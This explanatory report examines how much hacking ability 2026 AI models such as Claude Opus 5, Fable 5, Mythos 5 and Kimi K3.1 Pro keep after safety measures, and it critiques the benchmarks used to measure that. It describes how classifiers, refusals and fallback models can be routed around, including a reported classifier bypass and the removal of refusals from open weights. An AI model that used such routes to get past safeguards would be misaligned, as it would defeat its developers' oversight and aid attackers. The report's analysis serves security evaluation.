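# How much hacking ability remains in public AI models after safety measures, and how claims that one model is uniquely capable are checked

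## Vulnerability finding, exploit writing and the safeguards placed on them

Large language models that write software can also search it for security flaws, and the strongest models of 2026 can turn some of those flaws into working attacks. The companies that build them want to give customers the programming skill without helping criminals. They leave hacking exercises out of training, train models to refuse certain requests, run automated filters on conversations and reserve some models for vetted customers. Some hacking ability remains despite these measures, and how much is disputed.

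In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described the model as able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Checking whether other models could do the same requires shared tests and access to the models, and outsiders often lack one or the other.

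### Finding a flaw and using it

Vulnerability discovery is finding a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Exploit development is writing code that uses a known flaw to make the software do what the attacker wants. For example, someone who notices that a vending machine's display goes blank when two people press buttons at the same moment has found a flaw worth reporting to the owner. To get free drinks, they would also have to learn what the machine does while the display is blank and make the trick work reliably, which many people who could spot the flaw couldn't do.

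Several steps separate finding a software flaw from exploiting it. The first evidence of a flaw is usually a proof of concept, an input that triggers the fault and often only crashes the program. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an input shows only that someone can reach or reproduce the bug, not that they can use it to cause harm. An attacker still has to build exploit primitives, which are small, reliable capabilities such as writing to a protected part of memory, and combine them until the program runs the attacker's own instructions. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) warns against conflating vulnerability finding with exploit writing, since an attack needs both and a model can improve at one much faster than at the other.

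Defenders need to find vulnerabilities as much as attackers do, because they cannot fix a flaw they do not know about. A maintainer who knows where the flaw is can often fix it without writing an exploit. Fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of generated inputs and wait for a crash, are a precedent. Carlini and colleagues recall that when fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried they would help attackers find flaws faster. They did, but fuzzing is now a routine part of how open-source projects protect themselves. The same researchers expect language models to favour defenders eventually, after a transition that may go badly. That advantage is not guaranteed, however. In explaining its safeguards, Anthropic acknowledges that attackers sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports or security patches, so a published fix protects only the people who install it in time.

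Exploit writing also has legitimate uses. Security teams write exploits to prove that a reported bug is serious, and companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems. Whether this work is a crime depends on who is doing it and under what authority, and a chat request gives little evidence of either.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 and sorted cyber requests to it into four groups. Prohibited uses include ransomware, while benign uses include debugging and fixing a flaw that someone has already identified. The other two groups are high-risk and low-risk "dual use". Exploit development and penetration testing are high-risk, and Anthropic intends to block them. Vulnerability discovery is low-risk if other widely available models or tools could also find the flaws, and high-risk if they would miss them. The policy therefore depends on a judgement about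 distinctive capability, meaning an ability that no other available model shows on the same task under the same conditions. A request can change groups solely because a competitor has released a better model.

### The models

Most of the evidence concerns eleven models that came out between April and November 2026.

| Released (2026) | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
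| April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic |
| April | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic |
| July | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with extra safeguards, but had to suspend it for almost three weeks that June (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It released Mythos 5, which has the cyber safeguards lifted, to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend widely used software. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model missing from the table, also matters because it answers many of the requests that Fable 5's safeguards stop.

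### The layers between a model and its user

One safeguard is to leave cybersecurity tasks out of a model's training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the safety report released with the model, states that the company did not deliberately train it on such tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes the omission as intentional and as a continuation of its practice with Opus 4.8. This is a milder step than removing everything about security from the text a model learns from. A model can also develop hacking ability without being trained for it. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic never explicitly trained Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws, and that the ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and unsupervised work.

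Developers also train models to refuse some requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse those that clearly enable unauthorised or destructive actions, such as stealing credentials or deploying malicious software. This training changes how the model responds but may not remove its ability to do these things. OpenAI has shown this by training GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the model differs from GPT-5.5 mainly in being more permissive on security work, and the company did not intend it to be much more capable.

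The term "safety tuning" can cover both withheld training and trained refusals, since both are training choices that aim to make a model less able or less willing to help with attacks. All other safeguards are guardrails, which are controls the developer adds around the released model.

The most visible guardrail is the safety classifier, a smaller automated system that scans requests and outputs and blocks those it flags as risky. Anthropic and OpenAI both run theirs in two stages. Anthropic first screens all traffic with a probe, a lightweight detector that monitors the model's internal activity. Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model, which uses the conversation and the probe's result to determine whether to block it. OpenAI starts with a fast classifier that checks only whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model assigns the response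 to a threat type and blocks it if that type is high-risk.

Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this buffer the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wider margin stops more attacks but also interrupts more harmless programming work. The boundary also varies between products. On Opus 5, Anthropic lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which software ships. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of what they defend and attackers often do not. Security researchers examining a commercial product may not have it either, and Anthropic accepts that it will block some of their innocent work.

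Access tiers let developers relax the blocks for users they have verified. OpenAI offers three levels: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing, under stronger verification and account controls. At the middle level, OpenAI still blocks activities such as credential theft and attacks on third parties' systems. Anthropic's comparable Cyber Verification Program removes some of Opus 5's blocks for approved security workers. Developers can also withhold the model and share only its output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is greatest when users can steer a model directly, and much lower when they receive only a patch or a security alert.

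Monitoring works after the fact and across conversations. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos 5, Fable 5 and later models of similar strength for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI may send an account that crosses a risk threshold to automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, who can restrict or ban it.

Several of these safeguards work only when the developer runs the model on its own machines. Anyone can download, run and modify the files of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot classify requests, verify customers or monitor accounts for copies that other people run. The files include the model's safety tuning, but users can remove the refusals it produces by modifying the files.

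### Underlying and accessible capability

Underlying capability is what a model can do with its safeguards switched off, while accessible capability is what an ordinary user can get from the released product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 uses tests of Mythos 5 to measure underlying capability and tests of Fable 5 to measure accessible capability. All its cyber capability scores come from Mythos 5 with safeguards off, so they are a poor guide to what the public can do with Fable 5.

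Retention is the share of a model's ability that remains after a safety measure, and measuring it requires a stated comparison model. The comparison is unusually clean for classifiers, because developers can run the same model with and without them. Classifiers leave the model's underlying capability unchanged and reduce only how much of it users can access. Measured retention also depends on what happens after a block. On most interfaces, Fable 5 hands a flagged request to Opus 4.8, so users still have access to whatever Opus 4.8 can do. Testers can count every block as a failure, which measures the classifier, or let Opus 4.8 take over, which measures the product. Both methods are legitimate, and they can give very different figures for the same safeguard.

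The effect of withholding cyber tasks from training is harder to measure because it changes the model's underlying capability. The right comparison would be an otherwise identical model trained with those tasks, but companies rarely publish results for one, if they train one at all. In practice they compare the model with a related one that also differs in size, age or general skill, and those differences may account for part of any gap in results.

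Refusals sit awkwardly between the two kinds of capability, since they come from training but mostly affect what a user receives. A model that declines a task and a model that cannot do it earn the same zero. To tell them apart, testers need a version that refuses less. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models for internal tests, and OpenAI gave two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a checkpoint of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals. (A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from a particular point in its training.)

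The accessible capability of a product like GPT-5.5 varies with the user's access tier. A verified defender gets closer to the underlying capability than a member of the public does. So does anyone who finds a bypass, or jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Monitoring barely affects the results of capability tests, because it limits how long a suspicious user can continue but doesn't change individual answers.

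Any measurement of a model's underlying capability is an estimate. OpenAI calls its own evaluations a lower bound because better prompting, further training, longer runs or different supporting software might draw out more capability than its testers saw.

### What the tests measure

Capture-the-flag tasks come from security competitions. To get the flag, a hidden piece of text, the model must find a weakness in a small, artificial target and exploit it. The score therefore doesn't separate skill at finding weaknesses from skill at exploiting them.

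A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model attempts a multi-step attack, such as moving from one machine to another until it reaches protected data. One range at the UK AI Security Institute has 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute cautions that its ranges have no active defenders and that the model starts with a foothold in the network and an objective, which makes them easier to attack than a real company's network.

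ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, tests exploit writing alone. For each of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, the model receives a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixed the flaw. Automatic checks record how many of 16 steps the model completes, from triggering the bug to running code of its choice. Because the patch reveals where the flaw is, the benchmark barely tests a model's ability to find flaws.

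Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz evaluation tests both vulnerability finding and exploit writing. It takes its name and targets from a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. The model gets a starting point in a fully patched program, with no hint about any flaw, and scores from 0.2 for causing a memory-related crash to 1.0 for taking control of what the program executes. The share of targets with a score above zero is a rough measure of vulnerability finding, and the share with high scores is a rough measure of exploit writing. Carlini and colleagues used roughly 7,000 starting points in April 2026, while the June and July system cards used about 830, all of which had inputs already known to cause a crash, so raw counts from April should not be compared directly with the later ones.

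Scores on all these tests also depend on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks its results. ExploitBench's harness has one setting that lets a model stop early and another that prompts it to continue. Scores also depend on how many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, each attempt can use. The UK AI Security Institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges and expected a higher limit to improve performance.

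Claims that one model writes better exploits can be checked with tests that have been run on several developers' models. Claims that it finds more vulnerabilities are harder to check, because Epoch AI found no benchmark for discovering them in source code that still left the best models much room to improve. It suggested that Anthropic's private OSS-Fuzz evaluation may be the closest thing to one. The evidence for these claims therefore has to come from the developer's own test, or from reports by people who used the model on real software with very different budgets.

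## How much ability remains when cyber training is withheld

Anthropic and Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, have each said they withheld cyber training from models they later released. The publicly known cases are Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic announced the effort on Opus 4.7 but did not say how large it was. There are published figures for the other two models, and both could still write many working exploits.

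Withholding cyber training can mean different things because a model learns in stages. It first learns from a large body of text and code, which includes security advisories and accounts of old attacks unless the developer removes them. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A developer can leave hacking exercises out of reinforcement learning without filtering the earlier data, or can filter both stages. Anthropic says only that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Moonshot says it removed cyber material from both stages.

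### Opus 4.7 and the "differential" reduction

When it released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model's cyber capabilities were less advanced than Mythos Preview's. It added that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities".

Reducing cyber ability "differentially" means lowering it more than other abilities. Making a model worse at everything would also make it worse at hacking, but no customer would accept the result. To demonstrate a differential reduction, a developer has to compare builds with and without the intervention on both ordinary programming and cyber tasks. Anthropic's announcement includes neither comparison. It also doesn't describe the method, so Anthropic may have omitted training exercises, filtered text or trained against the skill directly. The word "experimented" leaves open whether any of it worked.

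The gap in hacking ability between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview doesn't show how much Anthropic's intervention reduced that ability. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as less broadly capable, and a less capable model would probably be worse at hacking without any intervention. The announcement reports clear gains over Opus 4.6 in software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks, so whatever Anthropic tried didn't prevent programming from improving, though it might have improved more otherwise.

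Anthropic released the model with automatic blocking of prohibited and high-risk cyber requests, as a trial of the safeguards it wanted before a broad release of Mythos-class models. This blocking makes the reduction in the model's cyber ability hard to see from outside, because customers can't easily tell a blocked request from a missing skill.

### Opus 5 against Mythos 5

Anthropic published far more about Opus 5. The July system card compares it with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5. Testers switched off the safeguards, including the classifiers that restrict the released product, so the scores measure underlying capability. The last column below shows Opus 5's result divided by Mythos 5's.

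| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 as a share of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets scoring above zero | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Firefox 147, attempts with any progress (of 250) | 172 | 218 | 225 | 97% |
| ExploitBench, mean steps completed (of 16) | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 94% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 72% |
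| Firefox 147, full exploits (of 250) | 22 | 131 | 221 | 59% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

The top and bottom rows come from the same test, which uses roughly 830 OSS-Fuzz targets from 228 open-source projects. The difference between 79.4% and 80% is about five targets. Opus 5 took full control of the program on 4 targets and reached the grade just below that on 6 more, while Mythos 5 took full control on 13. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities and weaker at developing exploits.

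However, the 31% figure is uncertain because it compares only 4 completed exploits with 13, and both models succeeded on fewer than 2% of targets. If the models were equally skilled, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The evidence that Opus 5 is behind is stronger than the evidence for how far, because tests with more completed exploits also show it behind, but by a smaller margin.

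In the Firefox 147 test, Anthropic gave each model 50 groups of crashes in an old version of the browser and asked it to turn one of them into an exploit that could read and copy a secret. Each model made five attempts per group. The target was only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that normally contains it, so even an exploit that earned a full score would not be a working attack on a Firefox user. Opus 5 made at least some progress in 218 attempts and finished 131 of those (60%). Mythos 5 made progress in 225 and finished 221 (98%). The equivalent figure for Opus 4.8 is 13%.

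Anthropic reads the Firefox result, too, as showing that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding vulnerabilities. That reading is strange, because the test gives the model crashes that an earlier Claude model had already found. A model earns half a mark for gaining control of one of the processor's registers, the small slots that hold the values it is working on. This is an early stage of exploitation. The results support the conclusion that Opus 5 begins exploits about as reliably as Mythos 5 but finishes far fewer.

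On ExploitBench, the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 depends on the measure. In the setting that prompts a model to keep going, Opus 5 completed 94% as many steps as Mythos 5 on average. Over the two settings combined, it produced 75% as many full exploits. If Anthropic made its five attempts per flaw in each setting, each model had 410 attempts, and Opus 5 succeeded in roughly 24% of them and Mythos 5 in roughly 32%. The count of full exploits is the better measure of a model's ability to finish an attack. Average progress is also relevant if a skilled human might take over a half-built exploit, and on that measure Opus 5 is only slightly behind.

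The measured gap between models also depends on how much time they are given. In ExploitGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions, a model receives a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and must write code that uses the flaw to read a secret file. The system card reports 869 such flaws, while an earlier description by Anthropic gave 898. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 stays close to Mythos 5 when both have two hours but falls behind when they have six. One weakness of the benchmark is that the model being tested also judges whether its exploit used the intended flaw.

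#### The cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute tested early checkpoints of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and found a much smaller gap. On The Last Ones, which imitates a company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On Doing Life, a similar network with basic protections such as antivirus software on every machine, it reached step 22 of 23 at best. No model had gone past step 21 before, but Opus 5 completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models.

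The third range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Opus 5 captured three of its five flags in its best attempts. On average, it completed more steps than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model to have finished the range (in 3 of 10 attempts). The institute drew no strong conclusion from this range. Overall, it judged the three models similarly capable of attacking a small, weakly secured business network once they are inside it.

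The difference probably arises because the institute builds the ranges around outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which are common in real networks. An attacker gets through by recognising these familiar weaknesses and linking them over many hours, and probably has little need to write a memory-corruption exploit like those on ExploitBench. Anthropic's decision to leave cyber tasks out of training has no visible protective effect against this kind of intrusion.

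CyScenarioBench, designed by the security firm Irregular, also tests long attacks, but Opus 5 solved only 72% as much of it as Mythos 5 did, which complicates that account. Its scenarios include monitoring that responds to the intruder and simulated employees who vary in how careful they are, whereas the institute's ranges record detections without responding to them. Opus 5 may therefore be worse at coping with opposition. But Anthropic used only nine challenges, so one or two unusual ones could shift the result by several points.

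### What else separates Opus 5 from Mythos 5

Mythos 5 differs from Opus 5 in more than cyber training, so the last column of the table does not measure the share of hacking ability that remains when a developer withholds that training. Anthropic sells Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. The price suggests that Opus 5 is cheaper to run, and perhaps smaller, but this can't be confirmed because *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter article on the release, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

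Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5 doesn't say that Mythos 5 received cyber training. If Mythos 5, like Mythos Preview, gained its hacking ability without explicit training, then the two models don't differ in this respect, and the gap between them must come from something else.

Results on other tasks suggest that Opus 5 is particularly weak at writing exploits, rather than somewhat weaker than Mythos 5 at everything. Opus 5 beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering, and came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on the programming test CursorBench. It also outperformed Mythos 5 on some of Anthropic's AI research tasks. On a hard version of a task that asks for faster code to train a language model, it achieved a 14-fold speed-up, compared with 8-fold for Mythos 5. These results are only a partial check, but they are what one would expect if Opus 5 lacked training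 that Mythos 5 received.

A compiler-writing test points the other way. Asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, Opus 5 passed 80.9% of the complex tests and Mythos 5 passed 85.3%. Writing a compiler isn't hacking, but like exploit development it requires precise, low-level work in which an early mistake can ruin everything after it. Some of the exploit gap may therefore reflect a general weakness at that kind of work. I put more weight on the programming scores because there are more of them, but they cannot show what caused the gap.

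The comparison with Opus 4.8 is more informative about the policy because Anthropic withheld cyber tasks from both models. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the share of OSS-Fuzz targets with a crash doubled, full Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131, and full ExploitBench exploits rose from 2 to 99. Anthropic attributes the improvement to the model becoming more generally capable. Withholding cyber training may weaken a model relative to its contemporaries, but it did not prevent a large increase in hacking ability between these two generations.

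### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the cyber data

Moonshot published a kind of comparison that both Anthropic cases lack. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities grew with this training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the increase to security material scattered through its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. The company then removed both from the training of the version it meant to release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

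Maier adds that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That is hard to reconcile with the security tasks among the exercises, which somebody must have included, perhaps to teach defensive work. The case therefore differs a little from that of Opus 5, for which Anthropic says it never deliberately included such tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect on an in-house test of exploit development. The targets are recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, with the software's usual defences switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. A build trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin,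 2026) also reports Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models, 33.3% for K3 and 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, which is made by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Dividing 81.0 by 90.5 gives a retention of about 90%. Over the same change, the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%. Both figures are correct, so a company or a critic could choose whichever suited its case. Retention is the natural measure of what an attacker can still do. The doubling sounds dramatic mainly because there were so few failures to begin with.

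The unfiltered build scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, K3. Removing the cyber training data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3.

Allowing three attempts also makes retention look higher, because a model that fails once can still succeed on the next try. Suppose every task were equally hard and every attempt independent. A model that solves 90.5% of tasks within three attempts would then succeed on about 54% of single attempts, and one that solves 81.0% would succeed on about 43%. Retention per attempt would be 78%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures only illustrate how much the scoring rule can change the result.

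Another reason for caution is that the test was probably small. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21: 19 for the unfiltered build, 18 for V4.1-Flash, 17 for the released model and 7 for K3. The test may also have had some multiple of 21 tasks. If it had exactly 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the data removed, a difference that could easily be luck. The jump from K3 is too large to dismiss as luck.

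ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That promise depends on how the model ranks against others, so a small reduction in capability can be enough to keep it. By Moonshot's figures, the unfiltered build would have scored above V4.1-Flash, while the released one scored below it. Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But on a test of 21 tasks, each of those open models would be only one task apart from the next. Moonshot could also release more capable models without breaking its promise whenever the leading models improve.

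Kimi's position changed quickly. In July, K3 scored 32.2% overall in outside British and American testing, against an average of 76.2% for the leading US models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The released K3.1 Pro, with the cyber data already removed, performed comparably to Mythos 5 on a different set of tests (AI Security Institute, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

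Moonshot's comparison is still the best of the three for isolating the effect of withheld training, because the two builds come from the same developer and training programme and reportedly differ in their data. But the test is unpublished, and Maier gives no ordinary coding score for the unfiltered build. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, so it can clearly still program well. Without the unfiltered build's score on the same test, nobody can say whether removing the data also weakened general programming or selectively reduced hacking ability, as Anthropic intended for Opus 4.7.

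The comparison also covers only exploit development. The model gets a hint about each flaw, so the 90% is weak evidence of how well K3.1 Pro finds flaws nobody has pointed out. Moonshot defends open release partly on the grounds that it helps organisations inspect their own software, including old code that rarely gets a security review. Those organisations need a model that can find vulnerabilities, and Moonshot's figures do not measure how much of that ability K3.1 Pro lost.

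### Why programming skill carries over

Removing the two sources Moonshot had identified left most of the ability in place, so most of it must have come from somewhere else. Programming is the obvious candidate. Maier thinks the ability came with broad coding data, and Anthropic gives a similar explanation for Opus 5.

Hacking ability can plausibly remain when cyber training is withheld because coding models still learn to debug. A programmer chasing a crash reads unfamiliar code, works out how an input reached a place that could not handle it, changes something, and runs the program again to see what happens. A vulnerability researcher does nearly the same thing, but without a user's complaint to start from. A developer can hardly remove this skill from a coding model, because customers pay for it.

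Exploit development also requires knowledge that ordinary programmers seldom need, such as how a program arranges its memory and how to bypass protections against attackers. If general training teaches the programming skills but not this specialist knowledge, withholding cyber training should weaken a model's ability to write exploits but leave its ability to find vulnerabilities almost intact. Opus 5 fits this prediction well. It achieved 99% of Mythos 5's score on discovery and produced between 31% and 75% as many full exploits.

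The discovery half of that result could be an artefact of the test. Every OSS-Fuzz starting point in Anthropic's July selection had a known crashing input, and the two models scored within a percentage point of each other, near 80%. The remaining fifth may be too hard for both, in which case Mythos 5 could be considerably better at finding flaws without scoring higher. The test also covers only a narrow form of discovery, causing memory-related crashes, which fuzzers have been good at for years.

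The gap in exploitation could also arise without a difference in cyber training. A full exploit requires many steps to succeed in a row, so small differences in reliability multiply. A model that is 95% as reliable as another at each of ten steps will finish only about 60% as often. ExploitBench shows a similar pattern, with Opus 5 scoring 94% as high as Mythos 5 on average progress and 75% as high on full exploits. Two models with slightly different general skill would produce the same pattern even if neither had been trained on cyber exercises, so the split between discovery and exploitation is weak evidence about training.

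Kimi K3.1 Pro fits the prediction less well. It was trained without material aimed at the specialist knowledge in question, yet it kept about 90% of its successes on an exploit test. Opus 5 is further behind on ExploitBench, even though the patches there are also generous clues, so the source code and hint that Kimi received may not explain the difference. It may come instead from the three attempts, the size of Moonshot's test, or Mythos 5 not being a proper control for Opus 5. Exploit writing also improved enormously from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 without deliberate cyber training, which counts against a sharp division between the two skills. Both seem to carry over from programming, and exploitation seems to arrive later because it tolerates fewer mistakes.

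Removing data has shown more promise in research on other dangerous subjects. In their 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models lacked the targeted knowledge and resisted relearning it during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. No published result on hacking is nearly as clear, but these models were much smaller than K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters.

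Much of the contrast probably comes from differences between the subjects. Knowledge of a particular pathogen sits in a limited set of documents, and a model that has never read them cannot easily infer their contents from skill in other areas. Hacking depends more on procedure, most of which a model can practise on harmless code. A program also gives immediate feedback, so a model that lacks a fact about it can often find it by running an experiment.

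In the biology study, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the conversation, for instance through a search tool. Exploit tests also supply information by design, including source code, hints, patches and crashing inputs. A security professional on a real job would usually have most of these, and so would an attacker working from a published patch.

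## What refusals and blocking classifiers leave available to users

Opus 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept much of their hacking ability even without cyber training, so what the public can do with such models depends heavily on safeguards that act on individual requests. How much trained refusals and classifiers limit users depends on which requests they stop and what the user gets instead.

### What trained refusals stop

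Anthropic switched off the classifiers to test refusals alone, then gave its models 61 malicious requests in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's rules forbid these requests, which were for things like malware, code to overwhelm a website with traffic, and software for monitoring people without their consent. Over ten attempts at each request, Opus 5 refused 89% of the time, Opus 4.8 89.4% and Mythos 5 90.3%. The score covers only refusals, and some of the help Opus 5 gave in the other 11% of attempts may have been useless.

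The test also included 61 requests that Anthropic wants its models to accept, such as mapping a network, testing a website for vulnerabilities and interpreting the output of a penetration test. Opus 5 helped with 99.8% of these. Refusal training seems to leave nearly all dual-use security work available, including tasks close to the penetration testing that Anthropic uses classifiers to block on the released model.

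### One request to Fable 5

Suppose the maintainer of a library that opens image files asks Fable 5 to search the code for flaws that a malicious image could trigger. The probe would probably flag the request because it concerns security flaws, and pass the conversation to the second-stage classifier. Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges, and repeatedly added attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out by itself, since these make widespread abuse easier. The classifiers also check the model's output, so they can stop an exchange that looked harmless at the start.

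When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it divided requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. Harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, are clearly dangerous. Ambiguous requests clearly concern cybersecurity but could be defensive, and Anthropic's example is finding vulnerabilities. The classifiers block both kinds, so they would probably block the image library's maintainer. Anthropic later moved to four categories by splitting ambiguous requests into high-risk and low-risk dual use. It expects to allow many of the low-risk requests but acknowledges that it still blocks "a large fraction".

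Because of the safety margin, the classifier also blocks requests that are probably benign. If the maintainer instead asked Fable 5 to repair a memory error that a colleague had already found, the request would be benign under Anthropic's rules. But the classifier might still block it, because the conversation would contain much of the same code and vocabulary as a search for flaws.

If attackers are rare, most blocks will be false alarms even when the classifier is good. In an invented example where 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 99 of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest would make 99 correct blocks and 4,995 mistaken ones. A high block rate is therefore poor evidence that a classifier is stopping many attacks. Anthropic widened Fable 5's blocking further in June, when it added a classifier in response to a bypass that Amazon had reported. It admitted that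 the change would interrupt more routine coding and debugging.

### What the fallback model still provides

When a request to Fable 5 or Opus 5 is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Fable 5 users see a notice when this happens. In *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, Box, a company that stores business documents, tells customers to expect an answer from Opus 4.8 if they ask Fable 5 to hunt for vulnerabilities. Box adds that older models do find real bugs, at a lower rate, and that flaws Fable 5 notices during an ordinary code review probably won't trigger a block.

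The July test scores give a rough estimate of how much ability the user loses in this handover. Opus 4.8 caused a crash on about half as many OSS-Fuzz targets as Mythos 5, the unrestricted version of Fable 5, so a user moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 might keep about half of the measured ability to find flaws. The loss is much greater for exploit writing. Opus 4.8 produced 10% as many full Firefox exploits as Mythos 5, and less than 2% as many on ExploitBench. These shares are upper limits, because Anthropic ran the tests with safeguards off and the released Opus 4.8 has its own classifiers.

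Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives. This claim is misleading for vulnerability discovery. It is mostly right for exploit development, but too strong, because Opus 4.8 completed some of the Firefox exploits.

Blocked requests don't always go to Opus 4.8. Some blocks end the conversation, and developers who connect their own software to the models have to switch the fallback on. But users can also choose Opus 4.8 from the start, so Fable 5's classifiers can't reduce the capability available to them below what Opus 4.8 will do. Any better model on public sale raises that minimum. Opus 5 did so about six weeks after Fable 5 first came out, because it lets everyone search source code for flaws and is almost as good at finding them as Mythos 5. The maintainer of the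 image library could take the blocked request to Opus 5, at half the price. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it began sending Fable 5's blocked biology requests to the new model, but it announced no such change for cyber requests.

In automated audits of harmful behaviour, Opus 5 with its classifiers and fallback was slightly more willing to assist with cyberattacks than Opus 5 alone, because the fallback model, Opus 4.8, is more compliant. Anthropic argues that the whole system is still safer because Opus 4.8 can provide less help. That argument is convincing for exploit writing, where Opus 4.8 is far weaker, but less so for simple malicious tasks that both models can do.

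### What Opus 5 allows and blocks

Opus 5's rules for the general public allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code but block searches in compiled programs, penetration testing, and exploit writing. Anthropic allows source-code searches partly because of who usually holds the source code, and partly because looking for bugs is a normal part of writing secure software, for hobbyists as well as professionals.

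To test the boundary between allowed and blocked requests, Anthropic had a language model grade a sample of real vulnerability-finding conversations. Opus 5's classifiers blocked far fewer searches for vulnerabilities in source code than Fable 5's did, but only slightly fewer searches in compiled programs. In a separate test on clearly harmful requests, Opus 5's classifiers flagged nearly as large a share as Fable 5's did.

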